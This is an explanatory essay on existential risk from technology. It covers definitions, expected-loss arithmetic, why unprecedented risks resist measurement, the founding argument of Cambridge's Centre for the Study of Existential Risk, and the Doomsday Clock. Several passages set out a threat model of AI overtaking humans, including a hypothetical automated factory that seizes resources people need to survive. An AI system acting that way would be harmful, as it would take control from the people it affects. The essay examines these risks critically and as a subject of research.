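# Public warnings about existential risk from technology, and the difficulty of measuring that risk

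## What existential risk is, and what it would mean to measure it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual technological examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Physicists began to warn of dangers on this scale around the time of the first atomic bombs, and biologists, philosophers, computer scientists and professional campaigners have since done the same. Because the events they warn of have never happened, nobody can use past cases to estimate how often they happen or how bad they would be.

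The people who issue such warnings work in several kinds of organisation. The oldest are scientists' associations, such as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which dates from 1945, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, from 1969. Among university centres, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and has since closed. The *About us* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives 2012 as its starting year, but *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review by two of the centre's researchers for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, gives 2011. Outside the universities, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute opened in 2011, the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The campaign group PauseAI began in 2023. Staff of AI companies mostly warn as individuals or by signing open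 letters.

### Definitions and thresholds

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". A disaster can therefore be existential even if humanity survives it. Humanity might live on but never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom described as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. It might also reach maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair, or reach it in a good form and later ruin it.

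Which outcomes count as existential risks under Bostrom's definition depends on what "desirable" means. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports the criticism that Bostrom's picture of a good future owes much to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to extend human abilities, and that most people alive probably do not share it. The United States Congress avoided this problem in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction (quoted in *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke, 2024). A permanent world regime that blocked all further technological progress would count under Bostrom's definition but not under the act's.

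A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible. The threshold for "very large" is a matter of convention. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, which accompanied a book by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, includes a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage and excludes one with 10,000 deaths. The editors saw no need to draw a line in between. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, sets the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at the Cambridge centre submitted to the British Parliament, gives both 10% of humanity and more than 10 million deaths as thresholds. Others have proposed 25% of the population.

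In a world of 8 billion people, the 10% threshold is 800 million deaths, eighty times the lower threshold. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the count that Sundaram and Mani use and perhaps 20 million on upper estimates, so it may pass the lower threshold but is far below 10%. The influenza of 1918 killed only 5.4% of the people then alive, even at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. The clearest historical case above 10% is the Black Death. Anyone who gives a probability of "global catastrophe" without naming the threshold could mean an event that happens every century or one that happens once in a millennium.

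Global catastrophes have precedents, but existential ones do not. Avin and colleagues point out that this follows from the definition, since a species cannot meaningfully recover from an existential catastrophe, and one that had already suffered it would be extinct or permanently diminished. The fossil record shows that species die out, but it is a poor guide to humanity's odds of extinction because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh puts it, humans are quite different from other species.

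### Probability, severity and expected loss

Probability is how likely an event is within a stated period and under stated conditions. Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened, in deaths, lost healthy years, money or lost future. Everyday talk of "risk" runs the two together, and so does some technical talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) separates five specialist uses of the word, and in many disciplines the standard one is now a product, which analysts of nuclear reactor safety brought into their field in 1975:

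expected loss = probability × severity

A hypothetical world of 8 billion people faces two dangers. One has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everybody, and the other is certain to kill 8 million people.

1/1,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

1 × 8,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

A planner who looked only at expected loss would pay exactly as much to remove either danger.

A probability means little without the period it covers and the severity of the event it describes. A danger with a 0.1% chance of striking in any one year has about a 9.5% chance of striking over a century, if the yearly chance stays constant. Sundaram and Mani compare two figures for volcanic eruptions that differ in severity. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure, 1 in 10,000, is for an existential catastrophe this century, while a figure of 1 in 6 from Mani and a colleague is for an eruption large enough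 to threaten civilisation. Sundaram and Mani take the gap as a warning that speculative numbers can badly understate a danger, but much of it may be a difference in severity, because an eruption could threaten civilisation without causing an existential catastrophe. Governments have tried to build separate scales for severity for this reason.

Most people would consider one of the two dangers in the example worse than the other, and that may be reasonable. If 8 million people died, the survivors could investigate, rebuild and guard against a repeat, but if 8 billion died, nobody would be left to do so. Multiplying deaths by probability doesn't account for this irreversibility.

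A count of deaths also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Derek Parfit, in a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills 100%. At today's population, the step from peace to 99% kills 7.92 billion people, and the step from 99% to 100% kills another 80 million. Parfit expected most people to consider the first step the greater loss, but he thought the second was very much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and extinction would forfeit all that time. Bostrom estimated this loss at 10<sup>16</sup> lives, assuming that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for about a century. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

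The formula can therefore count future generations as part of severity, and the dispute is over whether it should. Bostrom assumed that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. On that assumption, the severity of extinction is so great that almost any probability above zero ranks it above other risks. The ranking then hardly depends on how well anyone estimated the probability, which should make a careful reader uneasy. If people who may never exist are given no weight, the severity is 8 billion deaths, which would still be the worst event in history. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites critics with a different objection, that concern for hypothetical future lives can draw attention away from disasters that existing peoples, especially marginalised and indigenous ones, already suffer.

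Multiplying probability by loss also leaves out people's attitudes to risk. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, compares two hazards. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade, which is 500 expected deaths over ten years, or 50 a year. The expected losses are equal, yet Sandman judged that the public would probably accept A and certainly not B. That preference is a value judgement about concentrated disaster, so comparing expected deaths cannot show it to be wrong.

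### Counted frequencies and first-time events

The risk from car accidents is easy to measure because accidents are numerous, they happen under similar conditions from year to year, and officials count them. A 2016 article in *The Atlantic* put the yearly toll at one person in 9,395, or about 0.01%, and people would soon know if that doubled the next year. Floods are rarer, but hydrologists have long records of river levels. They can use these to work out how often the water reaches a given height and to estimate how often it would rise somewhat above the highest level recorded.

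Probability in this sense is a frequency, and the method can be extended to some natural threats to the whole species. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the chance that one strikes in the coming century as 1 in 120,000. Another team used how long the genus *Homo* has lasted to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. That estimate may not fully apply today, because early humans did not depend on power grids and global food trade.

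There is no such record for a new technology. Humanity's long survival is evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, as Bostrom argues, but not about threats that humanity has only just begun to create. Researchers can still work from partial precedents. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews 67 published claims about existential hazards and describes two ways to do this. The first is to assume that small and large events follow one mathematical curve, fit the curve to the small ones, and read off the chance of an enormous one. Some researchers have done this with deaths from biological attacks, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption that whatever produced the small attacks would also produce the enormous one. The second is to break the disaster into a chain of steps, each with some precedent,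 and multiply the probabilities of each step given the earlier ones. Several teams have used this method to estimate the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza starts a pandemic. Errors also multiply, so in a chain of four steps, an estimate three times too high at every step gives an answer 81 times too high.

When there are no precedents, the only probability available is subjective, meaning a degree of belief that a person states, defends and revises as evidence arrives. Expert forecasts of extinction are largely of this kind. In most of science the starting belief matters little because later evidence outweighs it, but Beard and colleagues note that evidence about extinction is so sparse that the starting belief has a disproportionate influence.

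The analysis itself may also be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment destroys the Earth. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that their reasoning is seriously flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Bostrom argues that possible flaws often account for most of the risk when the calculated probability is very small, above all for poorly understood phenomena and new technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports risk estimates for one particle collider, the American RHIC, that range from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million.

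Readers can easily mistake an assumed number for a measured one. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction in a model to decide how much weight to give future generations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that the review had "suggested" this chance. In a full-page pull-quote, they called it an estimate and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* built its 2016 article around the comparison. After a critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published a correction. The magazine also corrected its text, but misplaced a decimal point. Sandman, who tells the story, thinks that the case for precautions survived. The comparison itself was unsound because it set a death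 rate from accident records beside a number assumed for a model.

Specialists use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes, as in the dispute over future generations. More data normally reduces uncertainty, but for existential risk the decisive observation would be the catastrophe itself.

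A danger that is hard to measure can still be large. Bostrom compares it to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion, and says the cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell. He also says that staying out is rational if the expected harm of entering outweighs the expected benefit. Judging that requires a rough probability that the cave contains a lion, even if there is little evidence to base it on. The probability can also change in response to a warning. Beard and colleagues observe that people who take a threat more seriously may do more to prevent it, so a successful warning can make its own forecast look exaggerated.

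### Awareness, concern and salience

It is easier to find out whether a warning has changed anyone's mind, because pollsters can ask. They need to distinguish awareness, concern and salience. Awareness is knowing that somebody has claimed a risk, and pollsters usually test it by seeing whether a person names the risk unprompted. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the risk. Salience is how high they rank it against other issues, such as prices or health care.

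An invented poll shows how awareness, concern and salience can diverge. Before a campaign, 5 people in 100 name AI when asked what might threaten humanity, and afterwards 20 do. Average worry about AI stays at 6 out of 10, and AI stays fifteenth among the issues that people want the government to deal with. The campaign has quadrupled awareness without changing concern or salience. Its organisers could truthfully announce a success, while a legislator who reads only the ranking would see no reason to act. Polls can also make concern look high among people who had never thought about the danger, because asking them how worried they are about extinction tells them about it.

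Sandman gives several reasons why people often know about a danger without worrying about it or acting on it. When asked to compare the risks in their lives, people correctly put car crashes near the top, but they still drive carelessly because the danger is familiar and they feel in control. They disregard extinction for other reasons. They find it hard to think of something as both terrible and unlikely, so they focus on one and dismiss the other, and they treat a disaster bigger than any they have heard of as impossible. Many see nothing they could do about extinction, or regard it as somebody else's job. Others are already so frightened that they refuse to think about it, as Sandman believes many did about nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. These are a practitioner's judgements, but they imply that a more alarming message from campaigners may push people who are already in denial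 further into it.

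## The founding argument of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

In 2012 Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn proposed a research centre at Cambridge to study dangers that nobody knew how to measure, and they gave that difficulty as a reason to start. Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Rees, a cosmologist, was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Tallinn was a software engineer who had helped to found the internet phone service Skype.

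### From a taxi to a research centre

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), a column for *The New York Times*, Price recalls sharing a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew of the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to improve itself could soon leave humans far behind, but he had never met anyone from the software business who found it so pressing. Rees had been writing about catastrophic risk, mostly from biotechnology, for a decade, and Price decided to bring him and Tallinn together. Hebden reports in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), a profile of the centre, that they met when Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a lecture, and that the three agreed there and then to set the centre up.

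The founders launched a website in June 2012. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reproduces their opening statement, which lists possible dangers from AI, biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. They wrote that the seriousness of these risks was "difficult to assess, but that in itself seems a cause for concern", given the size of the stakes. They wanted much more scientific research on the subject and proposed to steer a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards it.

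Price told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with very well-respected people to "counter any perception of flakiness". The first advisers included Nick Bostrom, the Harvard geneticist George Church and David Spiegelhalter, Cambridge's professor of the public understanding of risk. Stephen Hawking joined later. Funding took longer to secure than advisers, and the first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015.

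Price used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that arise from human technology and so are "our fault". He excluded natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, which Bostrom's definition covers, because scientists had studied them comparatively well and they were arguably smaller. Tallinn was concerned about AI, but Rees soon influenced the centre to take on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well.

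### Price's reasons for concern about AI

Price's column contains the fullest argument that any of the founders made in public at the time, and it rests on three propositions. Human intelligence is an accident of biology, limited by such things as the width of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare. It also gives humans control over their environment and other species. Technology will probably overcome the biological limits, by altering human minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only faster and better. If that happens, humans will lose the advantage on which their control has always depended.

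Price argued that machines could harm people without being hostile to them. When the University of Cambridge announced the project in November 2012, he pointed to gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their habitat, even though humans are not hostile to them. In the column he imagined an automated furniture factory that works out how to increase its output by taking over resources that people need to survive. He answered readers who thought computers would always lack something that minds have by saying that the machines would not need it. A factory that cannot write philosophy may still be better than people at controlling the environment. He also challenged sceptics to say which step in the evolution of the brain a machine could never reproduce.

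Price allowed that biology might already have reached some maximum, or that copying it might be beyond human engineers for the foreseeable future. He claimed no great expertise and had not seen a strong case for pessimism as deep as Tallinn's in the taxi. But he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humanity would come through the change in reasonable shape, and he thought that lack was itself cause for concern. He had argued the same way on the website. His three propositions give reasons to think that machines could overtake people and that it would matter a great deal if they did. They don't yield a probability, and the only date he offered was this century or the next.

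### Robots in the headlines

The university's announcement drew wide coverage, much of it about killer robots, including HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon*. Fox News' *terminator center to open at cambridge university* described the project as a center for "Terminator studies", although it also listed climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology beside AI. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, collected more examples, including a claim that readers were more likely to die from robots than from cancer.

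That headline was a distortion, but it had a basis in the university's own announcement, which began with Good's ultra-intelligent machine, was mostly about AI and repeated Tallinn's comparison with cancer. The headline left out that Tallinn was speaking of himself, and of his pessimistic moments.

Some coverage also simplified Price's most quoted remark. He said that people tended to regard AI risk as flakey, but that since nobody knew how serious the risks were, or over what period, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) gives the remark in full. BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* reports scientists warning that it would be dangerous to dismiss a potential robot uprising. The BBC also quoted Price's description of machines that are "not malicious" but whose interests don't include people,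 though only near the end, well below a picture of the Terminator.

Some writers were more sober. In *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, Coghlan (2012) listed runaway robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. In BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement*, the commentator Michael Cook compared the project to a humourless version of a Tom Lehrer song about nuclear annihilation, but he quoted the core claim in full and conceded that this might be the biggest question in bioethics.

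Rees told an interviewer for WNYC Studios, an American radio producer, that he was amazed at how positive the response had been. He agreed with her that a disaster's likelihood has little to do with how much coverage it gets. He saw this as another reason to have academics sort the risks, because the ones that make the best stories may be the least probable. By 2015 Price thought that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic, partly thanks to the centre. The centre may well have helped, but well-known people in the industry, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, had also been voicing concerns in the preceding months. Price's impression, as a founder of the centre, is not enough to separate the two influences.

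### The argument in premises

The founders never set their case out as a formal argument. Put together from their statements, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Human technology may now, or soon, be able to cause human extinction.
2. Nobody can show that the chance of this is negligible.
3. Nobody could undo the loss, so humanity cannot learn to avoid it by trial and error.
4. Studying the danger costs very little beside what is at stake.
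5. Ridicule keeps the subject out of serious research, so the study will not happen unless somebody makes it respectable.

The claim about technology is better supported for some technologies than for others. In 2012, laboratories were already altering viruses, but nobody had built anything like Good's machine. Rees told WNYC that he hoped the probability of a runaway computer catastrophe was zero, but that he didn't know.

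The founders had a strong argument against relying on trial and error, since nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. In the Centre's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), Rees complained that people in rich countries fret about air crashes and traces of carcinogens in food but neglect events that could devastate the world if they happened "even once".

The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* page lists a grant of $2,744,668 to Cambridge, with Price as director, for the three years from October 2015. That is about $915,000 a year, a small sum for a university, let alone a government. The danger of doing research can matter more than the money spent on it. The first seminar in a series that the centre began in 2015 was about experiments to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals through the air. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch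 calculated that one year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths, because there was a small chance that the virus would escape and start a pandemic that might kill more than a billion people. Derek Smith, a co-author of one of the original studies, answered that the results would help governments decide whether to spend millions on stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry. He, too, was defending research by the value of what people could learn from it, but this research could itself start the catastrophe.

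The claim about ridicule is psychologically plausible. Practical Ethics describes a "silliness heuristic", by which people judge from the surface of a message whether it is worth considering and dismiss it before checking with any expert. The habit can sustain itself, since a subject that sounds silly attracts few serious researchers and so continues to sound silly. Rees feared that scaremongers would fill the gap. Ridicule is not evidence of whether a danger is real, since many claims that sound silly are silly, but it helps explain why so few people had looked into the subject.

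### Research, advice or alarm

Together, the premises make a good case for research. A funder can reasonably support three postdocs without believing that extinction is likely, as long as the funder thinks the possibility is not absurd and the research might produce some knowledge.

A government official who hears that a risk is hard to assess can reasonably agree to watch it, and might ask scientists to report on it. Before following advice to restrict a technology or spend billions, however, the official has to compare the risk with others, which requires a rough idea of its probability. In an interview for the World Economic Forum, *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, Rees (2014) described a modest first step, in which the centre would bring scientists together to draw up a register of new risks and separate the ones worth thinking about from science fiction. As a reason, he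 cited a student who behaved suspiciously at a flying school before the attacks of September 2001. The warning sign was missed because nobody had seriously thought about people flying airliners into buildings.

The founding argument gives the least support to public alarm. People who hear that scientists are alarmed will usually conclude that the danger is probable, but the founders said they did not know whether it was. Rees came close to encouraging such alarm when he told WNYC that he hoped to quantify the threats and "perhaps exert a bit of propaganda" so that people would take them more seriously. He gave a better defence of going public in his 2014 interview, where he argued that politicians attend to what their voters demand, so scientists have a duty to talk to the public, including about how much science still doesn't know.

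The founders' favourite comparisons blur these differences. Rees compared the work to insuring a house that the owner doesn't expect to burn down, and Tallinn compared it to wearing a seat belt. Both precautions are cheap, and people have counted house fires and car crashes for generations. Insurance also pays out after a disaster, but human extinction would leave nobody to receive the money. Price did mention that a seat belt occasionally makes an injury worse. A precaution against a poorly understood technology could also increase the harm.

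### What a study would be worth

Economists can measure the worth of research of this kind by its value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before deciding.

Suppose a planner thinks a technology is equally likely to have a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. A remedy would halve the risk in both cases, but it would do as much harm as the loss of 25 million lives, counting the money spent and the technology's forgone benefits.

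If the risk is 1%: ½ × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000,000 lives saved

If the risk is 0.001%: ½ × 0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000 lives saved

The average is 20.02 million lives, which is less than 25 million, so a planner who has to decide at once should reject the remedy.

Suppose a study could determine which risk figure is right before the planner adopts the remedy. The planner would then adopt it only if the higher figure were right, for a net gain of 15 million lives, and would lose nothing if the lower figure were right.

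½ × 15,000,000 + ½ × 0 = 7,500,000

The study is therefore worth 7.5 million lives, although it protects nobody directly. All of its value comes from the planner's uncertainty, since a planner who already knew the right figure would gain nothing from it. In this sense the founders were right that the difficulty of assessing a risk can itself be a reason to act, as long as the action is to study the risk further.

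The credence of one half has no basis. If the planner instead gives the 1% figure a credence of only 1 in 1,000, the study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the remedy.

1/1,000 × 15,000,000 = 15,000

Its value has fallen by a factor of 500, and the planner cannot use any experiment or historical record to determine which starting credence was reasonable. The founders' conclusion has the same weakness, since it avoids measuring the risk itself only by relying on a credence about the risk, which nobody can measure either.

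This weakens the case for a small research budget less than the case for a remedy that would itself lose many lives. Even 15,000 lives would be an enormous return on a $2.7 million grant. Studies seldom settle anything, so suppose this one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. It is then worth 15 lives, at about $183,000 each, which is still less than rich countries commonly spend to prevent a road death. The remedy has no such margin, because at a credence of 1 in 1,000 it saves about 80,000 lives on average but loses 25 million.

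### Ignorance and evidence

A sceptic can object that not knowing how likely a disaster is gives no evidence that it is likely. Price's standard also makes the failure to build superintelligent machines a cause for concern, because they might prevent some other catastrophe and there are no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity will survive without them.

A defender can reply that the founders were talking about what to do, and that expected loss depends on the average of the possible risks. In the example that average is about 0.5%, some 500 times the reassuring figure. Uncertainty does push the expected loss well above the lowest estimate, but only if there is a positive reason to give the high figure a fair amount of credence. Price's three propositions are an attempt to supply that reason. Merely saying that a risk is difficult to assess doesn't supply it, because the same is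 true of countless dangers that deserve no attention. The objection therefore defeats the website's sentence on its own, but Price's longer argument still has to be judged on its merits.

Even insiders found those merits hard to judge. Price had met many scholars who considered the subject important and neglected, but they disagreed about where the danger lay. A Cambridge zoologist who worried most about designer bacteria found AI risk comparatively far-fetched. He then admitted that he was no expert, and added that in many areas even experts do little better than chance.

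### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that if a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, people can justify anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers discuss this through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's wager that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) describe someone who claims he can create immense well-being or suffering, depending on whether people do as he asks.

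Suppose a mugger demands a wallet and threatens to make 10<sup>15</sup> people suffer. His victim thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it. The expected number of sufferers is 1,000, so the victim should apparently hand over the wallet. If the victim becomes more sceptical and lowers the chance to one in 10<sup>18</sup>, the mugger can raise the threat to 10<sup>21</sup> people, and the expected number is again 1,000. Calling the chance zero doesn't solve the problem either, because when a probability is a degree of belief, zero means that no evidence could ever change the believer's mind.

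Some arguments about existential risk have the same structure. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's claim that, if the future might hold 10<sup>54</sup> years of life, reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth more than billions of present lives. They think members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available, tend to repeat such claims uncritically.

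The founders of the Cambridge centre had two replies to Pascal's mugging that are not available to the victim in the thought experiment. They could count only people now alive, which caps the loss at 8 billion lives, so a 1 in 8 billion chance of disaster amounts to at most one expected death, whatever the mugger claims. They could also argue that the probability isn't tiny, since someone who believes a risk is 1% is no more vulnerable to the mugger's argument than someone who buys fire insurance. A third proposal, to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, also blocks the mugger's argument, but it would let a planner divide one serious danger into a million separate scenarios and ignore each of them.

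### Thorstad on high risk and high value

The philosopher David Thorstad has disputed both factors in the multiplication. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he examined prominent estimates for climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, and argued that the evidence for the high ones is thin. In his paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues, more surprisingly, that reducing the risk is not more valuable when the risk is high.

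He starts from a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Halving this century's risk to 10%, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises that number to 4.5. If the risk is 2% a century, halving this century's risk raises the expected number from 49 to 49.5, the same gain of half a century. The gains are equal because, although halving the higher risk removes ten times as much danger this century, humanity is also ten times more likely to go extinct in each later century it reaches. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value in this model, however long the future might have been.

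The astronomical values that Bostrom and others describe depend on the belief that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Many people who work on existential risk believe something like this. They expect wiser institutions, settlements on other planets, or well-behaved superintelligent machines to bring the risk down. Thorstad finds the arguments for this view weak.

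His criticism weakens the founding case much less than it weakens the arguments from a vast future. The value of one century still includes the lives of everybody now living, and the worked example of the planner counted only those lives. The criticism is relevant to how the centre's supporters talk, though. Hebden wrote that the centre is at heart about "the value you put on the lives of future, unborn people", and the more an argument relies on those people, the more its conclusion depends on the risks in later centuries.

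### Whose idea of a good future

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then a researcher at the Cambridge centre, objected in *Democratising Risk* (2021) to the values built into the field's definitions. If an existential catastrophe includes the loss of humanity's potential, someone has to define that potential, and they argued that the dominant definition came from a small, unrepresentative group that favoured transhumanism and maximising total well-being across the far future. They recommended separating the study of how extinction or global catastrophe might happen from the ethical question of how bad it would be, and involving many more people in deciding which risks matter.

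Beard and Torres add that the same values kept the field's early researchers focused on a few technological dangers.

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whose work they discuss, calls such dangers "sexy" risks. They strike suddenly, fit into an academic discipline and appeal to people's pride in human ingenuity. Her "unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion, overfishing and shortages of fresh water, build up slowly and belong to no single discipline. She also thinks that extinction would be bad because of the harm to the people who suffer it, not because of the future that would be lost. On that view, killing everyone is not much worse than killing most people, and the slow dangers deserve far more attention.

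The Cambridge founders are less exposed to this criticism than Bostrom, because their statement was about extinction-level risks, and people with very different hopes for the future can agree that they don't want to die. But the founders did choose to put technology first, and they promised to shift probability from bad outcomes to good ones without saying who decides which outcomes are good. Separating the ethics from the science, as Cremer and Kemp recommend, would help with the first stage of research. It can't remove values altogether, since a government with limited money still has to decide whether to spend it on soil or software first.

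### From a list of dangers to the study of systems

The centre's researchers have since moved some way towards the critics' position. In 2012 the founders named technologies and asked how each might end humanity. According to Beard and Torres, a 2018 paper by Shahar Avin and five colleagues from the centre, including Rees, instead divides a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure of people or institutions to prevent or limit it. The centre later recommended the same division in its written evidence to the House of Lords.

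In a huge volcanic eruption, the critical system is the food supply, winds spread the dust that blocks the sun, and the human failure might be that governments kept no reserves and could not agree to share what food they had. Winds would also spread dust from an asteroid impact, or smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war, over the same fields. Researchers can examine food reserves and international agreements today without knowing the probability of any of these events, and a single improvement may help against all of them. This partly avoids the difficulty the founders began with. But a finance ministry still can't use this approach to decide how much to spend, because the benefit of a food reserve depends on how often people will need it.

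Studying estimates of existential risk has also made the centre's staff more critical of them. Rees had hoped to quantify the threats. In early 2020 the centre reported on a review of published probabilities by Beard, Rowe and Fox, which concluded that researchers in the field often relied on poorly made estimates when better ones existed. The same report describes a bibliography that volunteers and a machine-learning program keep up to date. In its first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts for it, which suggests that the subject was no longer short of academic attention, though the count does not measure the quality of the research.

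The centre's aims have broadened along with its methods. On its website it now discusses civilisational collapse as well as extinction, and since 2023 it has been part of a larger Cambridge institute that also includes the humanities and social sciences. In January 2020 it hired Lara Mani, who had developed video games to teach people in the eastern Caribbean about volcanoes. Her job was to find out which ways of communicating global risk are effective and how better knowledge of a risk might lead to action. In 2025 she and Sundaram wrote their review for the United Nations.

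## Warnings from nuclear scientists: the Doomsday Clock and nuclear winter

Two of the best-known warnings about existential risk came from scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses its Doomsday Clock to express how close it believes humanity is to disaster, which is a claim about probability without a numerical estimate. The researchers who warned of a nuclear winter in 1983 calculated how dark and cold the world would become after a nuclear war, but did not estimate how likely such a war was.

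### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945. When its editors wanted a designed cover two years later, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, she chose that time partly because it looked good to her.

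Until his death in 1973, the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided whether to move the Clock's hand. He talked to scientists and policy experts around the world and explained his thinking in the magazine. A Science and Security Board now makes the decision. Its 18 members are experts in fields such as nuclear science, diplomacy and military history. They meet twice a year and consult colleagues and a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin announces the decision each January.

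In 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, the Clock stood at two minutes to midnight. In 1991, after the two countries signed a treaty to reduce their arsenals and as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Bulletin moved it back to 17 minutes, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. The Bulletin began to take climate change into account in 2007. By 2018 the Clock was at two minutes again. The Bulletin has since switched to counting in seconds, and it set the Clock at 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025 and 85 in January 2026.

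The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains the Doomsday Clock's latest move. The board thought Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive and nationalistic. Three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate in 2025: the war in Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. China was adding warheads, the United States was planning a missile defence system partly based in space, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire.

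The board also cited record levels of carbon dioxide, the decline of American public health agencies, and the use of AI in military systems and its possible use in designing new pathogens. It warned about "mirror life", bacteria that scientists might build from mirror images of natural molecules and that could escape the normal controls on growth. It thought the rise of autocracy made all the other dangers harder to reverse, though it did not count autocracy as an existential threat itself. Its proposals included new arms talks between the United States and Russia and an international effort to prevent mirror life.

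### What 85 seconds means

The Bulletin's board has no formula for converting a treaty or a war into seconds. The move from 89 to 85 seconds in 2026 means only that the board thought things had become somewhat worse. In 1991 the hand was 1,020 seconds from midnight, twelve times as far away as in 2026, but the Bulletin does not claim that the danger is now twelve times as great.

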